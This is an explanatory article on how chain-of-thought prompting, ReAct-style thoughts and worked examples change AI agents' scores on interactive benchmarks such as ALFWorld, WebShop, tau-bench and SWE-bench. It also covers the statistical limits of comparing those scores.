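# Chain-of-thought prompting and worked examples in the testing of AI agents on interactive benchmarks

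## How an agent is tested and where the prompt enters

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. For several years researchers tested such models mainly with single questions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes that kind of test as a prompt, a response and some grading logic. In an interactive benchmark, the model acts repeatedly in an environment, such as a simulated household, a web shop or a code repository. Software carries out each action and returns the result to the model, which then acts again until the task ends or it reaches a step limit. Researchers call a model that runs in such a loop an agent.

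The tester places a prompt before the task. Most research on how to write this prompt has studied two choices. One is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets the model to write out its reasoning before it acts. The other is to include worked examples, which are tasks already solved, for the model to follow. Either choice can change a model's score even though its weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay the same. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and the prompt together, although most leaderboard readers want to know about the model.

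### One household task, turn by turn

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) presents a simulated household that an agent can explore through typed commands. One task is to put a spray bottle on a toilet. *ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) includes a complete solution, which shows the exchange between the agent and the household move by move.

The model first receives a description of a bathroom: four cabinets, a countertop, a garbage can, two sink basins, a toilet, and holders for towels and paper. It then receives the goal, which is to put a spray bottle on the toilet. The text doesn't include the bottle's location. The model returns a single command, "go to cabinet 1". The software passes it to the simulator, which reports a cloth, a bar of soap and a soap bottle. The model receives the whole record so far and returns "go to cabinet 2". That cabinet is closed, so the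 next command is "open cabinet 2", and the simulator lists a candle and spraybottle 2. The model takes the bottle, goes to the toilet and returns "put spraybottle 2 in/on toilet 1". The simulator confirms the move, and the attempt counts as a success.

That makes six actions. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) gives a four-action solution, which omits the wasted visit to cabinet 1 and, oddly, the opening of cabinet 2.

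The software has to send the whole record every time because a model keeps no memory between calls, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary, points out. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, the paper that introduced the prompt format of that name, give a compact notation for the loop. At step t the agent has a context of past observations and actions,

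c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t),

and it picks its next action a_t from a policy π(a_t | c_t), which assigns a probability to each possible action given that context. In the bathroom, o_1 is the description with the goal, a_1 is "go to cabinet 1", and o_4 is the list that includes the spray bottle. A good policy then puts most of its probability on taking the bottle as a_4.

The prompt p, which contains the instructions and worked examples, comes before o_1, so the policy is π(a_t | p, c_t). A tester who edits p can shift the action probabilities at every step, and a different action at step 1 also changes what the model sees at step 2.

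*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of eight interactive tests, treats the same loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. This is a standard mathematical model in which actions change a hidden state, the agent sees only part of that state, and a rule assigns a reward. Here the hidden part is the inside of the closed cabinet. In ALFWorld the reward is 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise.

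Liu and colleagues also sort attempts by how they end. Some finish normally. Others run out of rounds or fall into repetition, and a few exceed the length of text that the model can take in. The remaining two endings are an invalid format, where the reply breaks the rules for writing a command, and an invalid action, where the reply is correctly formatted but the command is not allowed. Liu and colleagues attribute both mostly to poor instruction following. A model with a sensible plan can still fail in these ways, so a better prompt could plausibly raise its score without improving its planning. ALFWorld itself is more lenient. When it cannot carry out a command, the simulator returns "Nothing happens" without giving a reason.

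### Four prompts for the same task

The prompts that testers give to agents combine two techniques from work on single questions. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which presented OpenAI's GPT-3 model, supplied the vocabulary for worked examples. It distinguishes zero-shot prompts, which contain only an instruction, from one-shot prompts, which include one solved example, and few-shot prompts, which include as many as fit, typically 10 to 100. The model's weights do not change in any of these cases. Whatever the model picks up from the examples lasts only while they remain in the prompt, and researchers call this effect in-context learning.

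Chain-of-thought prompting began as a change to the examples in few-shot prompts. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) rewrote the example answers so that reasoning steps came before each result. With eight such examples, the largest GPT and PaLM models (from OpenAI and Google) more than doubled their solve rate on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Models much smaller than about 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, and their scores fell.

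A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and added the sentence "Let's think step by step". On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, the OpenAI model text-davinci-002 solved 17.7% of the problems with neither technique, 33.8% with eight examples that showed only answers, 78.7% with the added sentence alone, and 93.0% with eight examples that included reasoning. Written reasoning raised accuracy far more than examples did in this test, but that may not hold to the same degree for agents, because they get new information after every action and have to produce commands in a fixed form.

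Applied to the spray bottle, the two techniques give the four prompts below. The last column shows the reply just after cabinet 2 opens.

| Prompt | Instruction | Worked examples | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act-only | Return the action alone | None, or trajectories without thoughts | "take spraybottle 2 from cabinet 2" |
| Zero-shot reasoning | Think first, then act | None | Reasoning in any form, then the same command |
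| ReAct format | Write a thought, then an action, each with its label | None | A short labelled thought, then the same command |
| ReAct with two worked examples | Often just a sentence that introduces the examples | Two full trajectories with thoughts | "Now I find a spraybottle 2. Next, I need to take it", then the same command |

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including observations, actions and any written reasoning. Agent prompts usually include only one or two as examples because each is long. Yao and colleagues note that tasks with many possible actions need more demonstrations, which can easily exceed the input limit.

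The original ReAct prompts always contained examples. For each type of household task, Yao and colleagues annotated three solved tasks by hand and made six prompts, one from each ordered pair. The name now also covers prompts that describe the format in an instruction. Kim and colleagues instruct the model to think about its current condition and plan ahead, then output an action. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses a baseline prompt with nearly the same instruction, the two labels and one worked example. Act-only prompts are still in use. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) includes one that lists ten permitted actions and asks the model to output one of them and nothing else.

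A written thought has no effect on the household. Yao and colleagues treat it as an extra kind of action, â_t, drawn from the space of all language, that only lengthens the context: c_{t+1} = (c_t, â_t). In the original setup, the thought takes its own turn and the model receives "OK" in return. Thoughts need not come at every step, and the spray-bottle solution has three for six actions. The first divides the task into parts and guesses where a spray bottle might be. No thought comes between the visits to the first and second cabinets.

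A thought affects the next action only through the context, so its influence can be measured. Kim and colleagues measured it with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on a task that involved heating an apple. With no thought, the model gave the correct "heat" command a high probability but also gave noticeable probability to other commands. A relevant thought concentrated the probability on suitable actions, and a mistaken one shifted it towards wrong ones. Over 134 tasks, the average entropy of the action distribution, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, fell from 1.23 without thoughts to 0.30 with them. Lower entropy means that the model commits more firmly to an action, whether or not the action is right.

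The table also shows how a comparison can go wrong. If the ReAct prompt has worked examples and the act-only prompt has none, any difference in score mixes the effects of reasoning and examples. Both Yao and colleagues and Kim and colleagues avoid this by deleting only the thoughts from the same trajectories. However, an act-only prompt that Yao and colleagues print, for a task about washing a lettuce, still contains one thought, although the caption describes it as having none.

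### Tool calls, and models that reason unasked

In all four prompts the reply is ordinary text. The software must find the command inside it, and the action fails if the model writes "I'll pick up the bottle" where the simulator expects an exact phrase. Modern interfaces also offer native tool calling. The developer supplies a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its inputs, and the model returns a structured request, such as the tool "take" with the inputs "spraybottle 2" and "cabinet 2". According to Hugging Face, the surrounding software receives this request directly and routes it to the right function. Developers train models to produce these requests, so there is much less need for a worked example to demonstrate the format. Some of the benefit of worked examples in 2022 may have come from demonstrating the format, in which case that benefit should have shrunk since.

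Reasoning models, which developers have trained to write long reasoning before they answer without being asked, complicate the act-only side of the comparison. Given the act-only prompt, an ordinary model writes the command immediately. A reasoning model may first write several paragraphs about cabinets in a separate part of its output, then return the same bare command. The visible trajectory looks act-only even though the model has reasoned at length. Scaffolds also differ in whether they pass this reasoning back to the model on later turns, whereas a ReAct thought always stays in the context.

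*Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) compares three ordinary models with five reasoning models in the same ReAct loop. The ordinary models reasoned because the prompt required it. The reasoning models were trained to reason, and then also had to write the thought that the prompt required. This comparison measures what trained reasoning adds to prompted reasoning, but not how either group would perform without reasoning. Testing that requires a model whose reasoning can be turned off or down, usually through a setting called reasoning effort.

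### The benchmarks

ALFWorld has six types of task: placing an object somewhere, cleaning an object and then placing it, heating one and then placing it, cooling one and then placing it, placing two objects, and examining an object under a lamp. Testers usually run the 134 tasks set in rooms that do not appear in the training data. Liu and colleagues estimate that a typical task takes about 35 rounds. Strong models now have little room for improvement on ALFWorld. In Zhou and colleagues' sample of 55 tasks, three ordinary models from 2024 completed between 84% and 95%.

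WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products. The agent receives a request for a product, such as a nightstand with drawers, a nickel finish and a price under $140, and must search, choose options and buy. It earns partial credit based on the share of requested attributes the product has, but the attempt counts as a success only if the product meets every requirement. Attempts are short, around five rounds each.

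Tau-bench (2024) has the agent act as a customer-service representative for an airline or a shop. The agent talks to a customer played by another language model, looks up and changes records through tools, and has to follow a written company policy. The grader checks whether the database ends in the correct state.

SWE-bench (2023) consists of real problem reports from open-source Python projects. The agent edits the project's code, and automatic tests show whether the edit fixes the problem. Many developers report results on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human engineers have checked.

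GAIA (2023) consists of questions with short, checkable answers. Finding an answer usually takes several steps involving web searches, calculations and various kinds of documents. Unlike ALFWorld, GAIA does not limit the agent to a small set of commands, so the choice of tools matters a lot.

### Success rates, luck and long tasks

The success rate is the number of finished tasks divided by the number attempted. It is an estimate, because a different set of tasks would have given a somewhat different figure. For a true rate p and n independent tasks, the standard error is

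√(p(1 − p)/n),

and a range of about two standard errors on either side covers the true rate roughly 95% of the time. With ALFWorld's 134 tasks and a rate near 50%, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points, so the range is about 8.5 points each way. Liu and colleagues used only 50 ALFWorld tasks, which widens it to 14 points. For 500 tasks it is still more than 4.

Many published differences are smaller than this. In Zhou and colleagues' ALFWorld results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 94.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, scored 89.1%. On 55 tasks that is 52 successes against 49, too small a difference to show that reasoning did harm.

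Testers can compare two prompts more precisely by running both on the same tasks and looking at the tasks that only one prompt solves, since the other tasks give no information about the difference. Suppose that, out of 134 tasks, a new prompt solves 20 that the old one failed and fails 10 that the old one solved. The new prompt leads by 7.5 points with a standard error of about 4.0, so the lead could be due to chance. A paper that reports only the two success rates omits the counts needed for this calculation.

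Scores also vary with the choice of prompt. On ALFWorld, Yao and colleagues tested six ReAct prompts that differed only in which solved tasks they contained and in what order. The average success rate was 57%, and the best prompt reached 71%. Anyone who tries several prompts on the test tasks and reports only the best result tends to overstate how well that prompt would do on new tasks.

Real effects of the prompt can also be large, partly because the tasks are long. If an agent must get all 20 steps of a task right, and has the same independent probability q of getting each one right, it succeeds with probability q²⁰. A prompt that raises q from 95% to 97% would therefore raise the success rate from 36% to 54%. The same improvement would raise it from 77% to 86% on a five-step task, and from 17% to 34% on a 35-step task.

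This calculation is only an illustration. Real agents can recover from errors, which makes it too pessimistic. The visit to cabinet 1, for example, was a wrong guess that wasted one step. Errors are also not independent. Shridhar and colleagues observed that an agent which always picks its most probable command tends to repeat a failed one, since the reply "Nothing happens" does little to change which command is most probable. Such loops can turn a single mistake into a failed attempt. A prompt may therefore raise the score by helping the agent detect and correct its mistakes, even if the agent makes just as many.

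### Scaffold, elicitation and latent capability

The prompt is one part of the scaffold around the model, which also includes tools, memory, error handling and the rule for when to stop. Hugging Face uses "scaffold" more narrowly, for the instructions, tool descriptions and format that the model works from, and calls the software that runs the loop the "harness". It also reports that makers of coding agents call the whole thing a harness. The broad sense of "scaffold" is more useful for reading benchmark scores, because changing any of these parts can change the score even if the model stays the same.

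Elicitation is the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can. The term implies that a model may have a latent capability, an ability that is present in its current weights but does not appear under the prompt in use. In the two founding papers on chain-of-thought prompting, Wei and colleagues concluded that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what large models can do, and Kojima and colleagues wrote of "untapped" capabilities.

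That reading is easier to defend for a bare instruction than for a worked example. "Let's think step by step" contains no arithmetic, so a model that solves more problems after reading it must have got the arithmetic from somewhere else. A solved household task, by contrast, shows the exact wording of commands, the order in which to search a room and the need to pick an object up before placing it. Verma and colleagues show a ReAct prompt in which the example puts a spray bottle on a toilet and the test task is to put a soap bottle on one. A model could do most of this task by copying the example, so its success would be little evidence of what it could have done without the example.

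Three questions follow about an agent's score. How much do reasoning instructions and worked examples change the score, and on which tasks and for which models? When the score rises, did the prompt bring out an ability the model already had, supply missing information, or only remove an obstacle such as an unfamiliar format? If one model scores higher than another under one prompt, does it still score higher under a different one?

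## Tests of the same agent with and without written reasoning

The simplest way to measure how written reasoning affects an agent is to run the same model on the same tasks twice, once with a prompt that asks for reasoning and once with a prompt that does not. If nothing else changes and the difference in success rate is too large to be luck, the prompt caused the difference. That conclusion applies to the model, prompt and tasks tested. The comparison does not show which part of the prompt caused the difference, and a reasoning prompt usually brings other changes, such as more text, more calls to the model or more advice.

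### ReAct on household tasks and shopping

In 2022, Yao and colleagues used Google's PaLM-540B to compare ReAct prompts, which include written reasoning, with act-only prompts, which omit it. The best of six act-only prompts completed 45% of ALFWorld tasks, against 71% for the best ReAct prompt and 48% for the worst. Across the six matched pairs of prompts, ReAct's relative advantage ranged from 33% to 90% and averaged 62%. The ReAct prompts averaged 57%, so the act-only prompts must have averaged roughly 35%, which puts the typical gain at a little over 20 percentage points.

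The gap between ReAct and act-only prompting looks smaller in the results for each type of task. The act-only results add up to 85 of the 134 tasks, or 63%, which is too high to come from the set of prompts that scored 45%. The figures seem to use the best of the six prompts for each type. The ReAct results add up to 101 tasks, or 75%, so a tester who picked the best prompt for each type would have found a gain of 12 points instead of 26. Act-only prompting apparently depended more on which examples the prompt contained. On tasks with two objects to place, the best result was 41% with or without thoughts.

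Yao and colleagues also read the trajectories and found that, without thoughts, the model often failed to divide the goal into parts or lost track of the state of the household. In one run it kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink basin that did not contain one. In another experiment, a person edited two thoughts in a failing ReAct run, deleting a false sentence from one and adding hints to the other. The agent then finished the task, but because it had human hints, its success does not measure the model's own reasoning.

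Yao and colleagues also tested ReAct with restricted thoughts. They rewrote the example trajectories with frequent thoughts that only broke down the current goal and named the current subgoal. They left out any reasoning about whether a subgoal was complete, which one came next or where an object might be. The restricted prompts averaged 48%, against 57% for ordinary ReAct, and the best restricted prompt reached 53%, against 71% for the best ordinary one, so the content of the thoughts mattered. The restricted prompts still scored well above the implied act-only average of 35%, so frequent reminders of the goal may have helped by themselves. On cleaning tasks, the restricted prompts did better than ordinary ReAct.

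On WebShop, with one worked example and 500 shopping requests, the success rate rose from 30.1% without written reasoning to 40.0% with it. The gap is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to luck, but the comparison used only one pair of prompts. The partial-credit score rose less, from 62.3 to 66.6. The reasoning may have helped mainly with the last details of a purchase. In one example, the model writes that a bench comes in the right size and in blue before it decides to buy.

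### Questions that need a search, and smaller models

The gains were much smaller on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from at least two Wikipedia articles. Agents could search Wikipedia one passage at a time. ReAct answered 27.4% of the questions correctly and act-only prompting 25.7%. Chain-of-thought prompting with no access to Wikipedia did better than both, at 29.4%. On FEVER, where the task is to check a claim against Wikipedia, ReAct scored highest at 60.9%, followed by act-only prompting at 58.9% and chain of thought at 56.3%.

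To find out why, Yao and colleagues classified samples of right and wrong HotpotQA answers by hand. Among the wrong ones:

| Cause of the wrong answer | ReAct | Chain of thought, no search |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 47% | 16% |
| Invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
| Search found nothing useful | 23% | Does not apply |
| Right answer in different words | 29% | 28% |

The two methods failed about equally often, so these shares can be roughly compared. Searching almost eliminated invented facts but introduced new kinds of failure. Yao and colleagues counted loops, in which the model repeats its earlier thoughts and actions, as reasoning errors. They thought the rigid alternation of thought, action and observation made the reasoning less flexible. Invented facts also appeared in the reasoning behind 14% of the correct answers from chain of thought and 6% of those from ReAct.

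Model size also mattered. On versions of PaLM with 8 and 62 billion parameters, prompted ReAct was the worst of four methods on HotpotQA, behind act-only prompting, chain of thought and a plain request for the answer. Yao and colleagues then fine-tuned the small models, training their weights further on 3,000 trajectories that had ended in correct answers, and ReAct became the best of the four. The fine-tuned 8B model outperformed every prompting method on the 62B model, and the fine-tuned 62B model outperformed every prompting method on the 540B model.

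Yao and colleagues attribute the poor prompted results to the difficulty of learning both reasoning and acting from a few examples. If so, a test that finds no benefit from ReAct prompting on a small model may reflect the model's ability to pick up the format more than the value of reasoning. But fine-tuning also trains the model on 3,000 solved questions, and Yao and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on ALFWorld or WebShop.

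### Board games and puzzles

Games test whether reasoning helps when the right action depends on an opponent or on a long plan. Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *GameBench*, had language models play nine lesser-known board, card and social deduction games against each other, a program that moves at random and, in a few matches, a person. They chose games for which they knew of no published strategy guide, so that the models would have less advice to remember. They then fitted a rating β to each player, such that player i beats player j with probability

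e^{β_i} / (e^{β_i} + e^{β_j}).

Chain-of-thought prompting raised the overall rating of GPT-4 from −0.89 to 0.16 and that of GPT-3.5 from −0.48 to 0.06. By the formula, GPT-4 with reasoning would beat GPT-4 without it in about 74% of matches, and the figure for GPT-3.5 is 63%. Without reasoning, GPT-4 rated below both GPT-3.5 and the random player, which rated −0.50. The human rated 1.76.

That surprising result depends heavily on individual games. Costarelli and colleagues write that GPT-4 lost every match of *Sea Battle*, but their tables show that it lost every match of a different game, *Air, Land and Sea*, where its rating was −7.38. According to the ratings table, reasoning helped GPT-4 in eight of the nine games. GPT-3.5 improved in five, got worse in three and stayed the same in one. Some of these results come from very few matches, so the overall direction is more reliable than the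 result for any single game.

In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models on Dynamic Tasks*, Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2025) got less consistent results with four open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. The basic prompt contained the rules, the history of play and the legal actions. One variant added a written reflection after every move. Another combined reflection with a list of rules of thumb that the model revised between rounds of play, and a third combined it with a planner that simulated up to three moves ahead. These additions go well beyond an instruction to think, so the comparison tests each variant as a whole.

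In a game with two slot machines, where an agent only needs to keep count of its winnings, reflection with planning lowered the median score of Llama 3 8B from 40.35 to 34.00. The median for DeepSeek-R1 14B, which reasons by default, fell from 41.00 to 32.05. Scores fell partly because the reflections contained warnings against pulling the same machine too often and the plans contained advice to switch back and forth, even after one machine had proved better.

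Harder puzzles gave mixed results. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between rods, reflection with planning raised the median number of correctly placed disks from 0.2 to 1.0 for Llama 3 8B but lowered it from 2.0 to 1.0 for Llama 3.3 70B. In Messenger, a game about delivering a message while avoiding an enemy, Mistral Nemo 12B's median score rose from −0.20 to 1.00, but its three runs ranged from −1 to 1. Wong and colleagues conclude that elaborate prompts mostly help small models on complex games. The evidence for that pattern is weak because each setting had only three runs.

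The follow-up on a two-disk Hanoi puzzle is more informative because it includes a random player and varies another part of the prompt. Mistral Nemo finished the puzzle in 2% of attempts with the basic prompt, 20% with reflection, and 42% with reflection and rules of thumb. The random player finished it in 32%. When the prompt listed the valid moves at each step, Mistral Nemo finished in 44% of attempts with the basic version and 66% with reflection. Reflection helped with or without this information, but the information helped more, and reflection alone did worse than random play.

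### Exploration in bandit problems

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose average payoffs it does not know. Each choice reveals only the chosen arm's payoff, so a player that settles on one arm too early may never discover the best one. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 could avoid settling too early in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024). In the main version, the model plays 100 rounds with five arms, one of which pays out 60% of the time and the others 40%.

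The prompts differed in five two-way choices, giving 2⁵ = 32 designs. Each prompt described the problem in terms of buttons or advertisements, included a hint about exploring or used neutral wording, and listed every past round or summarised each arm's record. The model was asked to name one arm or give probabilities, and to answer directly or reason first. Because winnings are noisy over 100 rounds, Krishnamurthy and colleagues also counted suffix failures, which are runs in which the model never chose the best arm in the second half.

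Reasoning alone did not reduce these failures. GPT-4 had a suffix failure in 5 of 10 runs with the most basic prompt, both with and without reasoning, though ten runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. With reasoning, GPT-4 picked the arm with the best record so far in 78% of rounds, up from 52%. This change did not necessarily help, since a simple program that always picks that arm fails in 48% of runs.

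Only GPT-4 succeeded, and only when its prompt combined the hint, the summarised record and a strongly worded request to reason. With this prompt, it had no suffix failures in 10 runs and a 3% failure rate in 40 longer runs. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues replaced the summary with the full list of past rounds, the failure rate in the longer runs rose to 12%. They did not test GPT-4 with the hint and summary but without reasoning, so the experiment does not show how much reasoning helped.

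The nearest substitute for a direct test is a comparison of GPT-4 with and without a reminder to reason at the end of each message. The reminder was added because GPT-4 did not reliably reason when only the opening instructions asked for it. Without the reminder, the otherwise identical prompt had 3 suffix failures in 10 runs, against none with it. The difference suggests that reasoning helps, but it could easily be due to chance.

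Later models have overcome at least one of the difficulties. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) gave models a finished record of play and asked only which arm had the best average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly when the record was long or the arms were close, which partly explains the earlier failures. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, was right every time. In a harder puzzle, where the best arm depends on changing circumstances, chain-of-thought prompting made GPT-4 worse. With condensed records, its accuracy was around 80–90% without reasoning and 60–85% with it. These tests cover single decisions, so they do not show how well GPT-5 models explore over a full run.

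### Measurements by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025

Developers have also tested reasoning prompts on their own agents. Anthropic's *The "think" tool* (2025) describes a tool that only records a thought, without returning new information or changing the database. The model can choose to call it between other tool calls, so it is in effect a ReAct thought in the form of a tool call.

Anthropic tested the tool with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark. The table below shows the share of tasks completed in a single attempt and an estimate of how often five separate attempts at the same task would all succeed. Extended thinking is Anthropic's name for reasoning the model writes before it starts its response.

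| Setup | Airline, one attempt | Airline, all five | Retail, one attempt | Retail, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tool nor extended thinking | 33.2% | 10.0% | 78.3% | 58.3% |
| Extended thinking | 41.2% | 16.0% | 77.0% | 54.8% |
| Think tool | 40.4% | 10.0% | 81.2% | 62.6% |
| Think tool with detailed prompt | 58.4% | 34.0% | No result | No result |

The text accompanying the table gives slightly different airline figures, 37.0% for the baseline and 57.0% for the best setup. The improvement is at least 20 points with either set of figures. The tool alone added only 7 points and did not raise the share of airline tasks that the agent would complete five times in a row, though Anthropic presents the improvement as a benefit of the tool.

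Most of the gain came with the detailed prompt, which contains instructions to list the relevant rules and check the plan against them, and two examples of how to think through a request. The examples also contain airline policy, such as the number of free bags for each class of member. Anthropic did not test the same prompt without the tool, so the additional 18 points could reflect better reasoning, a useful repetition of the rules, or both.

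The coding result is smaller but easier to interpret. On SWE-bench, Anthropic compared 30 runs with a version of the tool against 144 without it and found that the tool improved performance by 1.6% on average. The difference was far larger than chance variation between runs would explain. In December 2025 Anthropic added a note that recommends extended thinking over the separate tool in most cases, because extended thinking had improved.

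OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* reports a similar experiment on a model that does not reason unless asked. An instruction to plan before each tool call and reflect on the result raised the pass rate on SWE-bench Verified by 4%. Combined with instructions to keep going until the problem is solved and to use tools instead of guessing, the planning instruction raised an internal SWE-bench Verified score by close to 20%. If the effects roughly add up, the other two instructions contributed more than planning did.

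OpenAI does not say how many runs it did or make clear whether the increases are percentage points or relative gains. If they are percentage points, an increase of 4 points on 500 tasks is 20 tasks, which is not far beyond the difference that chance could produce between two single runs. Both companies tested their own models and published the results as advice to customers, so they may not have reported prompts that made no difference.

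### Switching reasoning off in newer models

Switching a model's built-in reasoning on and off is a cleaner test than editing a prompt, because the instructions can stay identical.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) tested the model HY4-Preview inside Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming tasks. The agent passed 23 of 45 difficult tasks with thinking on and 18 with it off. It passed nine tasks only with thinking and four only without it. If thinking made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 27% of the time, so the result is compatible with either a useful gain or no gain.

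*Sanzaru* (2026) reports a much larger effect for teams of agents on a cooperative task about a bomb, where teammates have different information. Teams running on Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of 216 episodes with thinking off. The rate rose to 30.6% with thinking limited to 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and to 59.7% with no limit. On a harder subset, where the bomb changes and several actions have to stay correct, the rate rose from 8.3% to 50.0%.

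With limited thinking, 34 fewer episodes ran out of time than with no thinking, while successes rose by 22 and wrong actions by 12. Some of the early gain therefore came from more teams acting in time, rather than from better choices among the teams that acted.

Two other comparisons suggest that the benefit depends on what the agent is doing. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus as controllers of simulated bodies. Thinking improved perception and planning but lowered success on tasks that need precise movement, such as alignment and navigation. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) studied a system in which one agent divides the work and others carry out the pieces. Thinking helped most when only that first agent used it. For the other agents, it improved results marginally or made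 them worse.

Reasoning at every turn may therefore be wasteful. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) trains an agent to skip reasoning when it is unnecessary, and reports that several existing agents already act without explicit reasoning on some turns.

These tests assume that disabling an agent's written reasoning stops the agent from producing it. *Thinking Inertia: LLMs Keep Thinking When Told Not To* (2026) examines whether models with thinking disabled still write out reasoning before the answer. It uses single questions, but the same problem would affect agents. If an agent keeps reasoning in its ordinary output, the act-only condition also contains reasoning, and the comparison understates the effect of written reasoning.

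*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) examines whether agents report their progress correctly during a task, and repeats its measurements with thinking on and off. Two services failed an initial check because they mixed reasoning into the answer. The study also left GPT-5.5 out of its conclusions because that model's reasoning is hidden and the length of its output didn't show whether the setting had any effect. On the four remaining models, thinking changed how well agents met their reporting duties partway through a task by between −12.5 and +7.5 points. Agents did 52 to 88 points worse partway through than at the end, so even the largest improvement from thinking was far too small to close that gap.

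### Separating reasoning from everything else in the prompt

A large, repeatable gain can have more than one cause. In *Reflect before Act*, Zeng, Rajkumar and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge its previous action before choosing the next one. Compared with ReAct, this raised success from 29% to 61% on 100 WebShop requests and from 91.8% to 98.5% on ALFWorld. The reply format leaves little room for reasoning. It consists of a verdict on the previous action, a correction if necessary and the next action. The software carries out any correction, so the gain may come partly from the agent's chance to undo its mistakes.

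The experiment has no act-only condition, and the baseline is weak. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ReAct scored 29% on WebShop, while the much older PaLM-540B had scored 40% on a larger sample. Zeng and colleagues took the ReAct prompt from the earlier work and added instructions about the output format. That prompt may have suited the newer model poorly. If so, part of the 32-point gain comes from replacing the prompt.

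Extra computation is another possible cause. A model performs a round of computation for every token it writes, so a long thought gives it more processing before it acts, regardless of the thought's content. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) tested a scaffold for visual puzzles with and without a think tool. Without the tool, the scaffold solved 51.75% of the puzzles, fewer than with it but still more than 20 points above a single chain-of-thought prompt. Most of the scaffold's advantage over the single prompt therefore came from other parts, including the division of work among specialised roles and the use of code to check answers. The paper reports that its results do not show whether the tool helped by adding tokens, by giving the model a private place to write, or both.

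The rising success rate in *Sanzaru* fits either explanation, since more thinking there also meant more tokens. The restricted ReAct prompts are some evidence that extra tokens alone don't explain the improvement, because agents given those prompts wrote frequent thoughts but still scored lower than with ordinary ReAct. However, Yao and colleagues did not match the two kinds of thought for length. A more direct test would replace each thought with text of the same length that has no bearing on the task.

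## Tests that vary the number, choice and source of worked examples

A worked example gives the agent information about the task, which an instruction to reason does not. Researchers have varied how many examples an agent gets, how the software picks them and who wrote them. The results range from gains of 20 percentage points to losses.

### From solved task to prompt

A prompt can include a solved task whole, in pieces or as a summary. *Synapse* (2023), an early system for operating websites and other software, inserts whole trajectories, but first has the model reduce each page to the parts relevant to the task. Some later systems insert only the part of a trajectory that resembles the current situation. In *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024), a model turns past trajectories into general routines, called workflows, which the software adds to the prompt for later tasks.

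The tester also has to decide which solved tasks to use as examples. The simplest choice is to use the same ones for every task. Choosing them by task type, as the original ReAct prompts did, works only if the type is available to the software in advance. Synapse compares the new task's description and starting state with those of stored tasks and inserts the most similar ones into the prompt.

Examples take up context, and the software sends them again at every step, so k examples of L tokens each add k × L × T input tokens to an attempt with T calls to the model. Two examples of 1,500 tokens add 60,000 tokens to a 20-step task. Images take up more context than text. *LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model with room for 256 demonstrations in text might have room for only 16 as images.

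### A retrieval agent, step by step

Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, had an agent build up its own stock of examples. They write a trajectory as

τ = (g, p, (o_1, r_1, a_1), …, (o_T, r_T, a_T), s),

where g is the goal, p a plan that the model writes at the start, and o, r and a the observation, reasoning and action at each step. The last item, s, is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The method works as follows.

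1. The agent attempts a training task. If s = 1, the software adds the trajectory to a database. It discards failures, because it is hard to tell which part of a failed attempt was wrong.
2. When a new task arrives, an embedding model converts its goal into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, and the software measures the similarity of two vectors u and v as cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖).
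3. The software fetches the k stored trajectories closest to the new goal and inserts them, and the model writes a plan.
4. At each step the software searches again, now with the goal, the plan and the latest reasoning as search keys. It inserts the closest excerpts.
5. The model chooses an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent goes back to step 4 until the task ends.

Retrieval by similarity finds useful examples, but because they resemble the new task, the model can also copy them, as with the spray-bottle solution when the new task involves a soap bottle.

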